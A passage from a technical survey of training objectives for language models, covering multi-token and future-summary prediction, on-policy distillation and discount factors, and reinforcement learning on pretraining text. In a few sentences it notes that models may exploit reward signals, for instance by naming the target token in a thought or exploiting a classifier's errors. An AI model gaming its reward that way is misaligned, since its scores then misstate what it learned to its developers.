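The exact wording of a distant passage is mostly unpredictable, but its subject is often predictable. *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a single extra head to predict a compact summary of the long-term future. One version of the summary is a bag of words, which records which words occur later but not their order. The other is the hidden state of a second language model that reads the text from right to left, so the state at a given point summarises everything after it.

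In Hu and colleagues' example, a bag of words is enough to distinguish the two cases, because both A and B always occur after S, whereas only one of them occurs after D. A summary can therefore carry information about combinations of tokens that separate heads miss, although a bag of words would still not show which letter comes first.

Mahajan and colleagues report improvements over both next-token and multi-token prediction on mathematics, reasoning and coding benchmarks, using models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, the largest among the successors to multi-token prediction described here. The right-to-left version requires training a second language model, so a fair comparison should train the baseline with the same extra computation.

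### Open-ended planning

Writing a pun or devising a mathematics problem has no single correct result, unlike puzzles such as Countdown, where a program can check the answer. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces four small tasks that imitate this kind of open-ended work. In one, the model learns a graph in which each parent node has several children, and has to produce new triplets of two siblings followed by their parent. The parent is like a punchline because it comes last, but the model has to account for it when choosing the siblings. In another task, the model produces triangles from a graph. In the other two, it writes edges in scrambled order, and the edges must fit together into a circle or a line.

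They score a model by the share of its outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. If a model writes 100 triplets and 80 are valid, but 30 of those 80 are copied from the training data and another 10 are repeats, its score is 0.40.

Nagarajan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B, an open model from Google, in the ordinary way and with teacherless training, which hides the true answer from the input, as in the path-star experiments. The teacherless models scored higher on all four tasks and copied less from the training data. In separate experiments, diffusion models, which refine all the tokens of a text together, also did better than next-token models. Next-token learning fails less severely here than on the path-star task, because the models still learn these tasks, though less well than the alternatives do from the same data.

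The sibling task should become easy if the parent comes first, since the model can then choose each child by a simple lookup. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that no reordering helps with the other tasks. In a triangle, each node must fit both of the others, whatever the order. Such tasks give a better reason to change the objective than a task that can be solved by reversing the text. They are still loose abstractions, and "original" only means a new example of a familiar pattern.

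They also got varied outputs without a new objective, by putting a random string in front of each training example and giving the model a new string each time they used it. The outputs varied even under greedy decoding, and the model did about as well as with ordinary sampling. They conjecture that it's easier for the model to settle on one idea at the start than to keep many possible ideas open while choosing each token.

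### Shortcuts that break the rules

Training a model to predict further ahead can make its next-step predictions worse. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two routes, A → C → E and B → D → E. A model that predicts two steps ahead learns that A leads to E, and that C and D both come just before E. In a simple linear model, the training signal for E strengthens both A → C and A → D, although A → D never occurs in the data.

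They found the same effect in small transformers that plan routes through graphs of 100 nodes. They chose cases where a legal and an illegal move lead toward the same later step. On a random graph, the total probability of legal moves fell from 0.995 with next-token training to 0.985 with four-token prediction. If every move were like these, the chance of making ten legal moves in a row would fall from 95% to 86%.

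On a larger benchmark of taxi routes in Manhattan, however, this did not make complete routes worse. The share of valid routes was 99.3% with next-token training, 99.7% when predicting four tokens and 99.5% when predicting eight, and these differences are close to the measurement error. The next-latent researchers also tested models on Manhattan routes, forcing random detours at 75% of the turns. Their next-token model completed 85% of the routes, compared with 95% for both multi-token and next-latent prediction. Looking ahead seems to help models learn the overall map but make them less accurate on a few local rules. That could be a bad trade in code or a proof, where a single illegal step spoils the result, but Zhong and colleagues tested only navigation.

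Their remedy, which is close to next-latent prediction, pulls the model's internal prediction for a later step toward the hidden state the network computes after reading the true intermediate steps. This raised the probability of legal moves in the four-token model from 0.985 to 0.990, about halfway back to the next-token level.

### Telling planning from better representations

A model that predicts more of the future may score higher without planning any better. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) describes the aim of these objectives as getting more information out of each training step, which could improve any skill. For example, Gloeckle and colleagues found that two-token prediction made very small models much better at completing a name that had already appeared in a story, a skill that only requires looking back. The advantage disappeared at 100 million parameters,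 where next-token models also learned the skill.

A developer can separate the two explanations by giving both models the plan, which in Countdown means all but the last equation of a correct solution. If the new model still does better, it is better at arithmetic. If the two models do equally well, the new model's advantage was in choosing the earlier steps. The published results suggest the advantage is in planning but don't settle the question. Most of the false equations were in the last line, where a model that had chosen the earlier steps badly could no longer reach the target with a true equation and wrote a false one.

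A second check is to reorder the task so that it no longer requires looking ahead, for instance by putting the parent before the siblings. A gain from planning should then shrink, while a gain from better general representations should mostly remain. The baseline needs the same data and training time, and ideally an extra objective that does not involve future tokens, such as predicting earlier ones.

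Classifiers that read hidden states provide less conclusive evidence. On children's stories, they predicted tokens up to 20 places ahead better from the hidden states of next-latent models than from those of next-token models. But as with rhymes, the network may not use this information, so the developer would also have to change the hidden state to represent a different ending and check whether the words leading up to it change. HumanEval scores are no help in choosing between the explanations, because writing a short program requires both a plan and a good knowledge of code.

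## Grading the model on text it wrote itself

A model trained to predict several tokens ahead still takes every prefix from existing text. To learn to recover from its own mistakes, it would have to train on prefixes it wrote itself. But the corpus doesn't supply a correct next token for those prefixes, so training needs another source of feedback on the model's choices.

### DAgger and scheduled sampling

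Imitation learning researchers faced this problem before large language models existed. In 2011, Stéphane Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner acts, an expert gives the action it would have taken in each state the learner reached, and these examples join the training data for the next round. If a model writes "Ice forms when", for example, the expert supplies the next word, "cooled". Each label still applies to a single action, so the horizon is zero, but the training data now includes situations that follow the learner's own mistakes. DAgger needs an expert who can respond to any state, and the people who wrote a web corpus can't do that.

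Scheduled sampling, which Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, needs no expert. During training, it replaces a growing share of the true preceding tokens with tokens sampled from the model, but the target is still the next token in the corpus. If the training text is "Ice melts when heated" and the model samples "forms" as the second word, the prefix becomes "Ice forms when" and the target remains "heated".

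Later that year, Ferenc Huszár objected that this objective has the wrong optimum. Suppose half of the corpus reads "Ice melts when heated" and the other half "Ice forms when cooled". A perfect next-token predictor would always write a true sentence. But if training always replaces the second word with one sampled from the model, that word is independent of the ending in the corpus. "Heated" and "cooled" are then equally common targets after either word, so the model with the lowest loss gives each a probability of 0.5 and writes a false sentence half the time. If training uses the true second word half the time, the best model still writes a false sentence a quarter of the time. More data wouldn't help, because these probabilities minimise the objective. DAgger avoids the problem because the expert sees the learner's prefix before choosing a target.

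Developers can use inverse reinforcement learning when they have demonstrations but no teacher to query. It infers a reward that scores the demonstrations above the model's own text. For example, a developer can train a classifier to distinguish human text from model text, then reward the model for text the classifier labels as human. The reward applies to any text, including sentences nobody has written before. However, the developer has to keep updating the classifier as the model changes, and the model may learn to exploit the classifier's errors.

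### How on-policy distillation works

If a stronger model is available, it can replace DAgger's expert. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, usually by training on text the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a simple version.

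For each prompt, the student writes several responses, and the software records the probability it gave to each token. The teacher then processes each finished response in a single pass, which shows how probable it would have found the same tokens. The reward for token y_t after prefix c_t is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$r_t=\log q(y_t\mid c_t)-\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t)$$

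Here q is the teacher and π_θ is the student. The reward is positive if the teacher gives the token more probability than the student does, and negative if it gives less. A policy-gradient update then uses these rewards to change the student's probabilities.

The reward at a given prefix, averaged over the student's choices, is minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. This is called the reverse KL divergence because it averages over the student's text, whereas training on the teacher's text averages over the teacher's. A student that can't fully match the teacher tends to learn one of the teacher's ways of answering and drop the others. The student also can't learn from tokens it never samples, so developers often fine-tune it on the teacher's text first.

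In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the student was asked how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan. The answer is zero because they melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that was entirely predictable from the working before it.

### Results and costs

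In its main experiment, Thinking Machines Lab began with Qwen3-8B-Base and fine-tuned it on responses to 400,000 prompts, written by a reasoning model. This brought its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, to 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The table compares the extra computation with an estimate for further fine-tuning, in units of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations:

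| Further training | AIME 2024 | Student computation | Teacher computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, up to 2 million prompts | about 70% (extrapolated) | 15 | 34 |
| On-policy distillation | 70% | 0.82 | 0.84 |

On-policy distillation takes about a ninth of the compute of fine-tuning if the fine-tuning data already exists, and about a thirtieth if the teacher first has to write it. Both figures depend on the extrapolation, since nobody ran the larger fine-tuning job. But the post's estimate assumes a 32-billion-parameter teacher, while the experiment used an 8-billion-parameter one, so it overstates the compute that distillation used.

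The post also cites a comparison by the Qwen team that doesn't rely on extrapolation. Reinforcement learning raised a model's score on AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised the same starting model's score to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps and then distilled the result back into the original model. The student matched its teacher in fewer than ten steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. Reinforcement learning was still necessary, because it produced the better behaviour that the student copied.

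An earlier version of the same model can also be the teacher. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data raised its score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the document score to 41%.

### On-policy training with a horizon of zero

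Thinking Machines Lab used a discount factor of zero, so each token received only its own reward. The lab's post says it chose zero for simplicity. It acknowledges that a positive discount factor is more correct mathematically, but reports, without giving figures, that no positive value improved performance in practice. A discount factor of zero also allows training on unfinished responses, because the training signal for each token doesn't depend on later rewards.

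This version of on-policy distillation is therefore still one-step training. The student's token becomes part of the next prefix, and the teacher scores what follows, but those later scores don't affect the training signal for the earlier token. Including them would give the objective a longer horizon, which is possible because the model trains on its own text.

Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, compares the alternatives. Let s_t be the gradient of log π_θ(y_t | c_t), as in the policy-gradient rule. The one-step estimator and the full-horizon estimator are

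$$\hat g_{\text{tok}}=\sum_{t} r_t\,s_t\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat g_{\text{seq}}=\sum_{t}\Big(\sum_{k\ge t} r_k\Big)s_t$$

The full-horizon estimator weights each token by its return-to-go. On average, it follows the direction that most reduces the reverse KL divergence over whole responses. The one-step estimator leaves out

$$\hat g_{\text{seq}}-\hat g_{\text{tok}}=\sum_{t}\sum_{k>t} r_k\,s_t$$

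This term doesn't generally average to zero, because the choice of a token affects which prefixes come later and so which rewards they bring. Rewards from before the token do average out, since the token can't change them. A discount factor gives a range of estimators between these two:

$$\hat g_{\gamma}=\sum_{t}\Big(\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k\Big)s_t$$

Setting γ = 0 gives the one-step estimator, and γ = 1 gives the full-horizon one. Zhang stresses that a γ below 1 generally changes the student's objective, whereas subtracting a baseline does not.

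Developers may prefer the one-step estimator because it is much less noisy. According to an analysis Zhang cites, the one-step estimator's worst-case variance grows with the square of the response length, while the full-horizon estimator's grows with the fourth power. If responses become ten times longer, the first bound rises by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10,000. Zhang proposes reducing the noise with a network that predicts the later rewards, but this is still a hypothesis.

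The reward contains the student's own probability, which training usually treats as a fixed number. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OPD+*, prove that this is harmless for the reverse KL divergence because the omitted term is a constant that averages out. For other divergences, it biases the update. When they trained the student with either the forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, it became worse at mathematics than before training. With the corrected update, it became better than the starting model in both cases. The correction concerns the reward for a single token and doesn't lengthen the horizon.

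### How the discount factor changes a choice

Suppose the student gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The immediate rewards are ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.154 for A and ln(0.3/0.4) = −0.288 for B. Suppose also that the student usually continues badly after A, so the next token's reward averages −2 after A and 0 after B, and that there are no further rewards.

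| Discount factor | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.154 | −0.288 |
| 0.22 | −0.286 | −0.288 |
| 1 | −1.846 | −0.288 |

Training favours A when γ = 0 and B when γ = 1. The preference changes near γ = 0.22, where 0.154 − 2γ equals −0.288. If the penalty came later in the response, the change would happen at a higher γ.

A might be the first step of an elegant proof that the teacher can finish and the student can't. The teacher's preference for A is based on the teacher writing the rest. If the student can't improve its continuation, training with γ = 0 still moves its probability of A to the teacher's 0.7, and the average total reward is 0.7 × (−2) = −1.4. With γ = 1, the best probability for A is about 0.24, which differs from the teacher's but raises the average total reward to −0.93.

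If the student can learn to continue A as the teacher would, the penalty disappears, and the best probability for A is 0.7 at any discount factor. In general, a student that can match the teacher everywhere has the same optimum with either horizon, because all the rewards average zero once the two agree. The horizon matters for students too small to match their teacher, and it can matter for any student during training, before it has learned to continue well.

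### Experiments with longer horizons

The clearest comparison comes from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *β-OPSD*. They used self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model but can see extra information, such as a reference solution. They kept the distillation target the same and changed only how much of the later reward each token received. They set γ below 1 for the longer horizon, to keep the sums from growing too large on long responses. The scores are the percentages of correct answers on three competitions:

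| Credit for each token | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward only | 49.44 | 32.78 | 13.06 |
| Its own and later rewards, discounted | 50.56 | 38.33 | 16.67 |

The longer horizon helped on all three, by 1.1 to 5.6 points. This is evidence that a positive discount factor can be worthwhile, although the size of the gain is uncertain because each AIME has only 30 problems.

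Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GR-OPD*, found that a longer horizon can also make training fail. They took a weighted average of the token rewards in each response and gave that score to every token. When they trained directly on this score, accuracy rose briefly and then fell for all five teacher–student pairs, while responses grew to nearly the maximum length.

Their remedy compares each response with others to the same prompt by subtracting most of the group's average score and keeping a controlled fraction. With this change, their method beat ordinary on-policy distillation in all five settings, by 10.9 and 11.5 percentage points in two of them. The horizon alone can't explain the gains because the group comparison changed too.

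The method's horizon is also shorter than you would expect from its default γ of 0.99. The weights shrink by 1% per token from the start of the response, so about 95% of the total weight falls on the first 300 tokens. Wang and colleagues found that teacher scores separated correct from incorrect responses best when they covered the first 1,500 to 3,000 tokens. The score for a token late in a long response mostly reflects earlier text, which adds noise but no information about the choice of that token.

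TOP-D, another 2026 method, adds the average of all later token rewards to each token's own reward. In the *SAVOR* experiments (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), it averaged 15.41% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 10.50% for ordinary on-policy distillation. But TOP-D also limits how negative a token's reward can become and scales the rewards differently. Zheng and colleagues attribute its gain to the limit on negative rewards, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of the horizon.

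Together, the experiments justify trying a positive discount factor, with a one-step run as the baseline. The developer should use the same teacher, reward limits and scaling in both runs and monitor response length.

### Failures on long responses

Long responses can make training unstable even when the horizon is zero. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with six limits on response length, from 500 to 15,000 tokens. They compared the student and teacher token by token, without passing later rewards back. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best. With limits of 10,000 or 15,000, training became unstable in its later stages, and there was less overlap between the tokens that the student and teacher rated as likely.

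In the 15,000-token runs, the student first became unusually uncertain near the end of its responses, and the uncertainty spread toward the beginning as training continued. This is probably because the teacher's scores are less reliable after a long stretch of student text, which is unlike the text the teacher would generate. A high score may also mean only that a continuation is predictable. If a student has started repeating a phrase, the teacher may assign a high probability to another repetition and so reward it.

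To test whether the teacher remained useful later in a response, Li and colleagues took student responses of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at different points and had the teacher finish them. When the cut came after 1,000 tokens, the teacher's accuracy was 0.37 higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, it was only 0.02 higher. Some of this decline may come from the student's mistakes becoming harder to undo, and responses this long may be worse than usual to begin with. In either case, the teacher's scores late in a response give the student little help in reaching a correct answer.

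A longer horizon would pass these less reliable scores back to earlier tokens. Discounting reduces their influence, but it also underweights real late consequences of early choices. Limiting response length avoids the problem only if the model can finish the task within the limit.

### When the teacher misjudges correct text

A teacher can give poor guidance even on short responses, because the reward measures agreement with the teacher, and a correct answer may differ from the teacher's. Thinking Machines Lab calls the reward "unhackable" because low divergence always means that the teacher assigns the behaviour a high probability. This protects against some forms of reward hacking, but the teacher can still be wrong.

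Li and colleagues, for example, distilled a 7-billion-parameter teacher into a 1.5-billion-parameter student that had already improved through reinforcement learning. Although the teacher scored slightly higher on the benchmarks, distillation made the student worse, returning it to about its level before reinforcement learning. Distilling from the student's own earlier version had almost the same effect. The teacher had been through the same kind of training as that earlier version, so distilling from it also pushed the student back toward its old way of reasoning.

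Self-distillation can penalise correct answers for being unusual. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a teacher that is a copy of the student with one correct solution in its prompt. This solution is usually of a common type, because the student produces more of those. The teacher then assigns higher probability to similar responses and gives a weaker signal to correct responses that solve the problem differently.

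They derive how this changes the best possible policy. Suppose a model uses a common method three times as often as a rarer one, and both are correct. At its optimum, reinforcement learning that rewards every correct answer equally would keep the ratio at 3 to 1. Now suppose seeing the sample solution doubles the teacher's probability for the common method and halves it for the rare one. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the ratio at the optimum becomes 3 × 2 ÷ 0.5, or 12 to 1. The derivation applies to whole responses, so a longer horizon doesn't remove the bias.

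Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this on finding paths through graphs, with Qwen3-1.7B as the student. The self-distilled models did well on the first attempt but solved few additional problems with more attempts, because they kept trying similar routes. On a harder set with some routes blocked, they failed completely. Models trained with reinforcement learning gained much more from repeated attempts. On four sets of science questions, self-distillation again gave better results on the first attempt and smaller gains from later ones.

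A developer can check the teacher before relying on it. In *Verify Before You Distill* (2026), the teacher attempts each prompt and an automatic checker grades its answers. If the teacher passes, the student learns from the teacher's token scores. Otherwise, the student trains on that prompt with reinforcement learning, using the checker for the reward. This method beat ordinary on-policy distillation in all six single-subject settings. When training combined several subjects, it raised the average over seven benchmarks by about one point. It can still penalise an unusual correct answer on a prompt the teacher solves, and it requires tasks whose answers a program can check.

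## Reinforcement learning on ordinary pretraining text

On-policy distillation needs a good teacher, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs answers that a program can check. Training on ordinary text requires neither, because the text already records what came next. Several groups have therefore turned ordinary text into reinforcement-learning problems. The model reads the beginning of a document and generates some text, and its reward depends on how the document continues.

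Some proposals have the model write a private chain of thought, which never becomes part of the document, before it predicts a single token. Others have it continue the document for several tokens or a whole sentence. The model's choice of one word affects the words it must predict next only when it writes a longer continuation.

### Thinking before a single token

In Quiet-STaR, proposed by Eric Zelikman and colleagues in 2024, a model generates a thought after each token of a text and is rewarded for thoughts that help it predict what follows. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) object that a model can earn this reward just by naming the target token in its thought. The model would still have to guess the token, since it writes the thought before seeing what follows, but the thought wouldn't need to contain any reasoning.

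Reinforcement Pre-Training rewards only the final prediction. The model reads a prefix from the corpus, reasons about it and predicts what comes next. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the true continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. A prediction may cover several tokens, but one correct token is enough for the full reward.

Suppose the true token has a probability of 0.2 without a thought, and a particular thought raises it to 0.4. Because the model samples its prediction, it receives a reward of 1 in 40% of attempts with that thought and 0 in the rest. Detecting that the thought helped therefore takes several attempts, or rollouts, and Dong and colleagues use eight per position. If each rollout has a 1% chance of being right, all eight are wrong 92% of the time, in which case the model learns nothing from that position.

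Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, remove this element of chance by rewarding the gain in log-likelihood:

$$r(c)=\log \pi_\theta(x\mid s,c)-\log \bar\pi(x\mid s)$$

Here s is the prefix, x is the true next token and c is the thought. The second term comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without a thought. If the copy assigns the true token a probability of 0.2, the reward for the thought in the example is ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.69, whichever token the model would have sampled. If a thought lowered the probability to 0.1, the reward would be about −0.69. A rise from 0.002 to 0.004 also gives a reward of about 0.69, although it would raise the average 0/1 reward by only 0.002.

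RLP samples 16 thoughts at the same position and subtracts their average reward from each thought's reward, so the update depends on how a thought compares with the others. If most of the others raise the probability to 0.5, training makes a thought that raised it to 0.4 less likely, even though that thought helped. The subtraction also removes the slow copy from the update, because its term is the same for all 16 thoughts. Hatamizadeh and colleagues nevertheless describe the copy as a protection against reward hacking, and report average scores between 38.8 and 39.5 depending on how fast it changes. By their formulas, its speed should make no difference, so unless their software departs from the formulas, the differences in score are probably due to chance.

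In both methods, every episode still ends at one true token. The horizon within the thought can be thousands of tokens long, since each token is an action that receives credit for the final reward. But the training software then discards the thought and the prediction, and takes the next prefix from the corpus. Each method is therefore a response-level bandit whose response is almost entirely reasoning. As with One-Token Rollout, training never explores the text that would have followed a different word.

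### A judge that sees only the thought

*BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes it harder to earn a reward without useful reasoning. One model reads the text and describes what the next word could be. A frozen second model, called the judge, receives only this description and assigns probabilities to possible next words. The reward is the probability it gives to the true word. In one example, the text is about someone who likes fruit and ate two of something for lunch. The first model describes fairly large fruits that a person might eat two of, and the judge gives the true word, "pears", a probability of 0.2, so the reward is 0.2.

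This reward is graded, but it still favours certainty about the most common word, as a 0/1 reward does. Shen and colleagues therefore subtract a small penalty when the judge's probabilities differ from those it gives after reading the text itself.

They trained two instruction-tuned models with five rollouts per position, on about 45,000 words from 178 short mystery stories. The baselines were cross-entropy training on the same words, and a version without a judge that gives a 0/1 reward for the model's own prediction. The averages over ten reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were:

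| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 67.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 62.6 | 36.4 |
| 0/1 reward | 66.4 | 61.5 |
| BOW | 70.8 | 67.4 |

BOW clearly outperformed the other training methods, but it improved on the original models by only 1.2 and 0.3 points. Cross-entropy was an easy baseline to beat because it made the Llama model repeat itself instead of answering. This shows that training on isolated words can quickly undo instruction tuning.

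The penalty also often made the descriptions so general that they hardly narrowed the choice of next word. People compared the reasoning of four versions of the Qwen model on 150 texts and could pick more than one as best. They rated BOW's reasoning the most thorough in 83% of cases, compared with 52% for BOW without the penalty. But they picked it as the best description of the word they expected in only 41% of cases, compared with 81% without the penalty.

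### Gains from single-token rewards

Dong and colleagues started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They trained it on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems with solutions, for 1,000 steps of 256 positions each. The trained model predicted 23.8% of the hardest held-out tokens correctly after thinking, while the original predicted 20.4% correctly without thinking. The original got only 1.4% right when it did think, so much of the training went into learning how to use thinking for this unfamiliar task.

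The trained model also improved on ordinary questions, from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. On 200 harder questions with checkable answers, it scored 56.3%, compared with 51.2% for the original model. After further reinforcement learning on both, the scores were 58.3% and 52.7%. Next-token training on the same corpus lowered the original model's score to 10.7%. As in the BOW experiments, this drop mainly shows that next-token training on plain text harms a model that has already learned to reason. None of these comparisons matched compute.

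RLP's best-known result is a 19% gain on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained it on a billion tokens from a general pretraining mixture, with 16 rollouts at one random position per document. The table compares it with the original model and with next-token training on the same billion tokens. The last column gives the scores after all three went through the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning:

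| Training | Overall average | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.32 | 39.34 |
| Next-token prediction | 30.85 | 39.90 |
| RLP | 36.03 | 42.51 |

The 19% is a relative gain over the untouched model, equal to 5.7 points. In mathematics, RLP beat next-token training by only about one point. The rest of its lead came from science questions, where next-token training had made the model worse. The overall average counts the science questions twice, once for each of two ways of sampling answers, which makes the lead look larger.

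After post-training, RLP's relative gain over the untouched model shrank from 19% to 8%. Ordinary post-training therefore also teaches much of what RLP taught, probably the habit of reasoning before answering. The score after post-training better measures what a developer would gain, and RLP was about three points ahead on that score.

### Writing a longer continuation

In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) reward a model for predicting whole sentences. The model reasons privately, then writes the sentence it expects next, and a judge model compares this with the real text. In one of the two tasks, the model sees only the preceding text. In the other, it also sees the sentence after the gap, which makes the task closer to filling in a missing step.

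The reward is 1 if the predicted sentence has the same meaning as the beginning of the real continuation, and 0 otherwise. At first, the judge compared the prediction with only one real sentence. This was too strict because sentences in a solution can range from a single formula to a whole argument, and the model often wrote more than one sentence's worth. Li and colleagues then gave the judge several real sentences and accepted any prediction that matched how they begin. This change made training more stable and raised scores in mathematics.

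This reward scores the whole sentence the model writes, and each word the model chooses affects the rest of that sentence. The horizon therefore extends to the end of the sentence, after which training returns to the real text. The judge accepts paraphrases, so if the real text reads "Ice melts when heated", the model can earn the reward with "Warming ice turns it to water". Good continuations that say something else, such as "Ice forms when cooled", earn nothing, even if they are just as true.

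They trained three base models on text from Wikipedia, scientific papers and online discussions, with eight rollouts per position. Each model first went through instruction tuning so that it could follow the task. The percentages of correct answers for Qwen3-4B-Base on two mathematics competitions were:

| Training after pretraining | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 20.6 | 21.9 |
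| Then next-segment rewards | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| Then verifiable rewards | 27.6 | 27.7 |
| Then next-segment and verifiable rewards | 29.9 | 29.0 |

Predicting sentences helped almost as much as training on problems with checkable answers, and doing both helped a little more. However, the mathematics corpus also included selected questions with answers, so it was not just ordinary web text. No model was trained on the same corpus with next-token prediction, with or without equal compute, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the reward.

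One of the larger gains elsewhere was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where Llama-3.2-3B rose from 16.7% to 28.3%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the model probably learned to give its answers in a usable form more than it learned science.

*Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (Hwang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) omits the private thought and has the model write just a few tokens of text. The paper works with fast-weight models, which compress everything they have read into a fixed-size memory. Errors in this memory can build up when such a model continues from its own text, and teacher forcing never tests for this buildup.

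The method divides a long text into eight parts and picks one position in each, favouring places where the model is uncertain. The model generates five tokens from each position. The reward is the average similarity between the model's hidden states at these tokens and its hidden states at the corresponding tokens of the real text. Training also keeps the ordinary next-token loss.

This rule can give partial credit for different wording. Hwang and colleagues give the example of "cars are fast" and "automobiles move quickly", which a token-by-token match would treat as entirely different. But the rule compares the texts position by position, so a paraphrase with an extra word at the start would probably score too low.

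Two pretrained models were trained further on 200 million tokens of text similar to their pretraining data. The 760-million-parameter LaCT averaged 13.1 on twelve long-input tasks before this training, 13.5 after more next-token training and 16.9 after training with the new reward. For the 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet, the averages were 14.2, 15.7 and 17.0. Both training methods used the same text, but they did not use the same amount of compute.

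Scores rose as continuations grew to five tokens, then fell at seven. This is probably because reasonable continuations differ more from each other as they get longer, so similarity to the real one becomes a worse measure of quality.

### Tokens that nobody could predict

All these rewards, especially exact matching, can fail to credit a reasonable continuation because it differs from the source text. In an example from Dong and colleagues, a mathematics text breaks off after "we can go over some", and the model's reasoning includes "examples", "steps" and "methods" as candidates. All three are reasonable, but a 0/1 reward credits only the word that appears in the document, so which line of reasoning training reinforces depends on chance.

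Over many documents the luck averages out, but the preference for the most common word remains, as it did for the 0/1 reward without a thought. RLP's log-likelihood reward discourages unfounded confidence. Suppose two words are equally likely, and a thought commits to one of them at random, giving it probability 0.9 and the other 0.1. The reward is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 half the time and ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 the other half, for an average of −0.51. A 0/1 reward doesn't penalize this commitment, because the model is right half the time either way.

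Another response is to choose positions more carefully. Dong and colleagues use a small model to find high-entropy tokens and skip the rest. This saves compute on easily predicted tokens, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the filter keeps arbitrary tokens, such as a character's name, along with tokens that are hard to work out, such as the result of a calculation.

For BOW, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini select words that take reasoning to predict. This made little difference, with averages on the ten benchmarks of 70.8 and 67.4 for the selected words and 70.6 and 66.3 for the same number of random words. PretrainZero, a method from late 2025, trains base models on Wikipedia both to pick passages worth predicting and to predict them.

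Dong and colleagues also tried other reward functions, including one that gives a wrong prediction a small reward equal to the probability the model assigned to it. The results were similar, which they take as a sign that the method is robust. But all the variants give the highest reward for matching the document's token, so these results are weak evidence about how the method would perform with a different kind of reward.

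Direct comparisons mostly favour graded rewards. In the BOW experiments, the 0/1 reward lowered both models' benchmark averages. Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared RLP with Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT) on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. After training on the same mathematics text, RLP averaged 43.4 and RPT 41.7, although RPT received rewards at many more positions. On another dataset, with equal numbers of rewarded positions, RLP scored 42.9 and RPT 35.7. Hidden-state similarity beat exact matching by only 0.3 points for LaCT and 0.5 for DeltaNet.

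The larger differences come from developers comparing their own method with a rival one, so they may overstate the advantage. Exact matching (the 0/1 version) also did well at what it rewards, beating BOW in five of twelve comparisons when the task was to choose the right next word from a short list.

### Cost against ordinary pretraining

Ordinary pretraining gets a training signal at every position of a text from a single pass through the network. RLP generates up to 16 × 2,048 = 32,768 tokens of thought for each token it rewards, so using it at every position of a corpus could mean generating about 33,000 times as many tokens as the corpus contains. Hatamizadeh and colleagues made the amount of computation practical by choosing one position per document, but a run on 170 million tokens then produced rewards at only about 100,000 positions.

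Using fewer rollouts seems a better way to save compute than shortening the thoughts. Reducing the rollouts from 16 to four lowered the average score only from 42.2 to 41.4, while cutting the thoughts to 512 tokens lowered it to 24.7, well below the original model's 34.0.

A fair comparison between RLP and next-token training uses the same compute for both. In the one such test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, RLP trained on 170 million tokens of reasoning-heavy text, and next-token training used 6 billion tokens of the same kind. RLP averaged 43.4, compared with 38.0 for next-token training and 34.2 for the original model. Six billion tokens looks like enough to match RLP's compute. RLP generated at most 3.4 billion tokens of thought, and generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on it, so generating and training on these thoughts took at most about as much compute as training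 on 4.5 billion tokens.

The baseline may still have been too weak, because it used the same very low learning rate as RLP, and next-token training might have gained more from a higher one. The test also matches the number of arithmetic operations rather than training time, and generation takes longer than ordinary training for the same number of operations.

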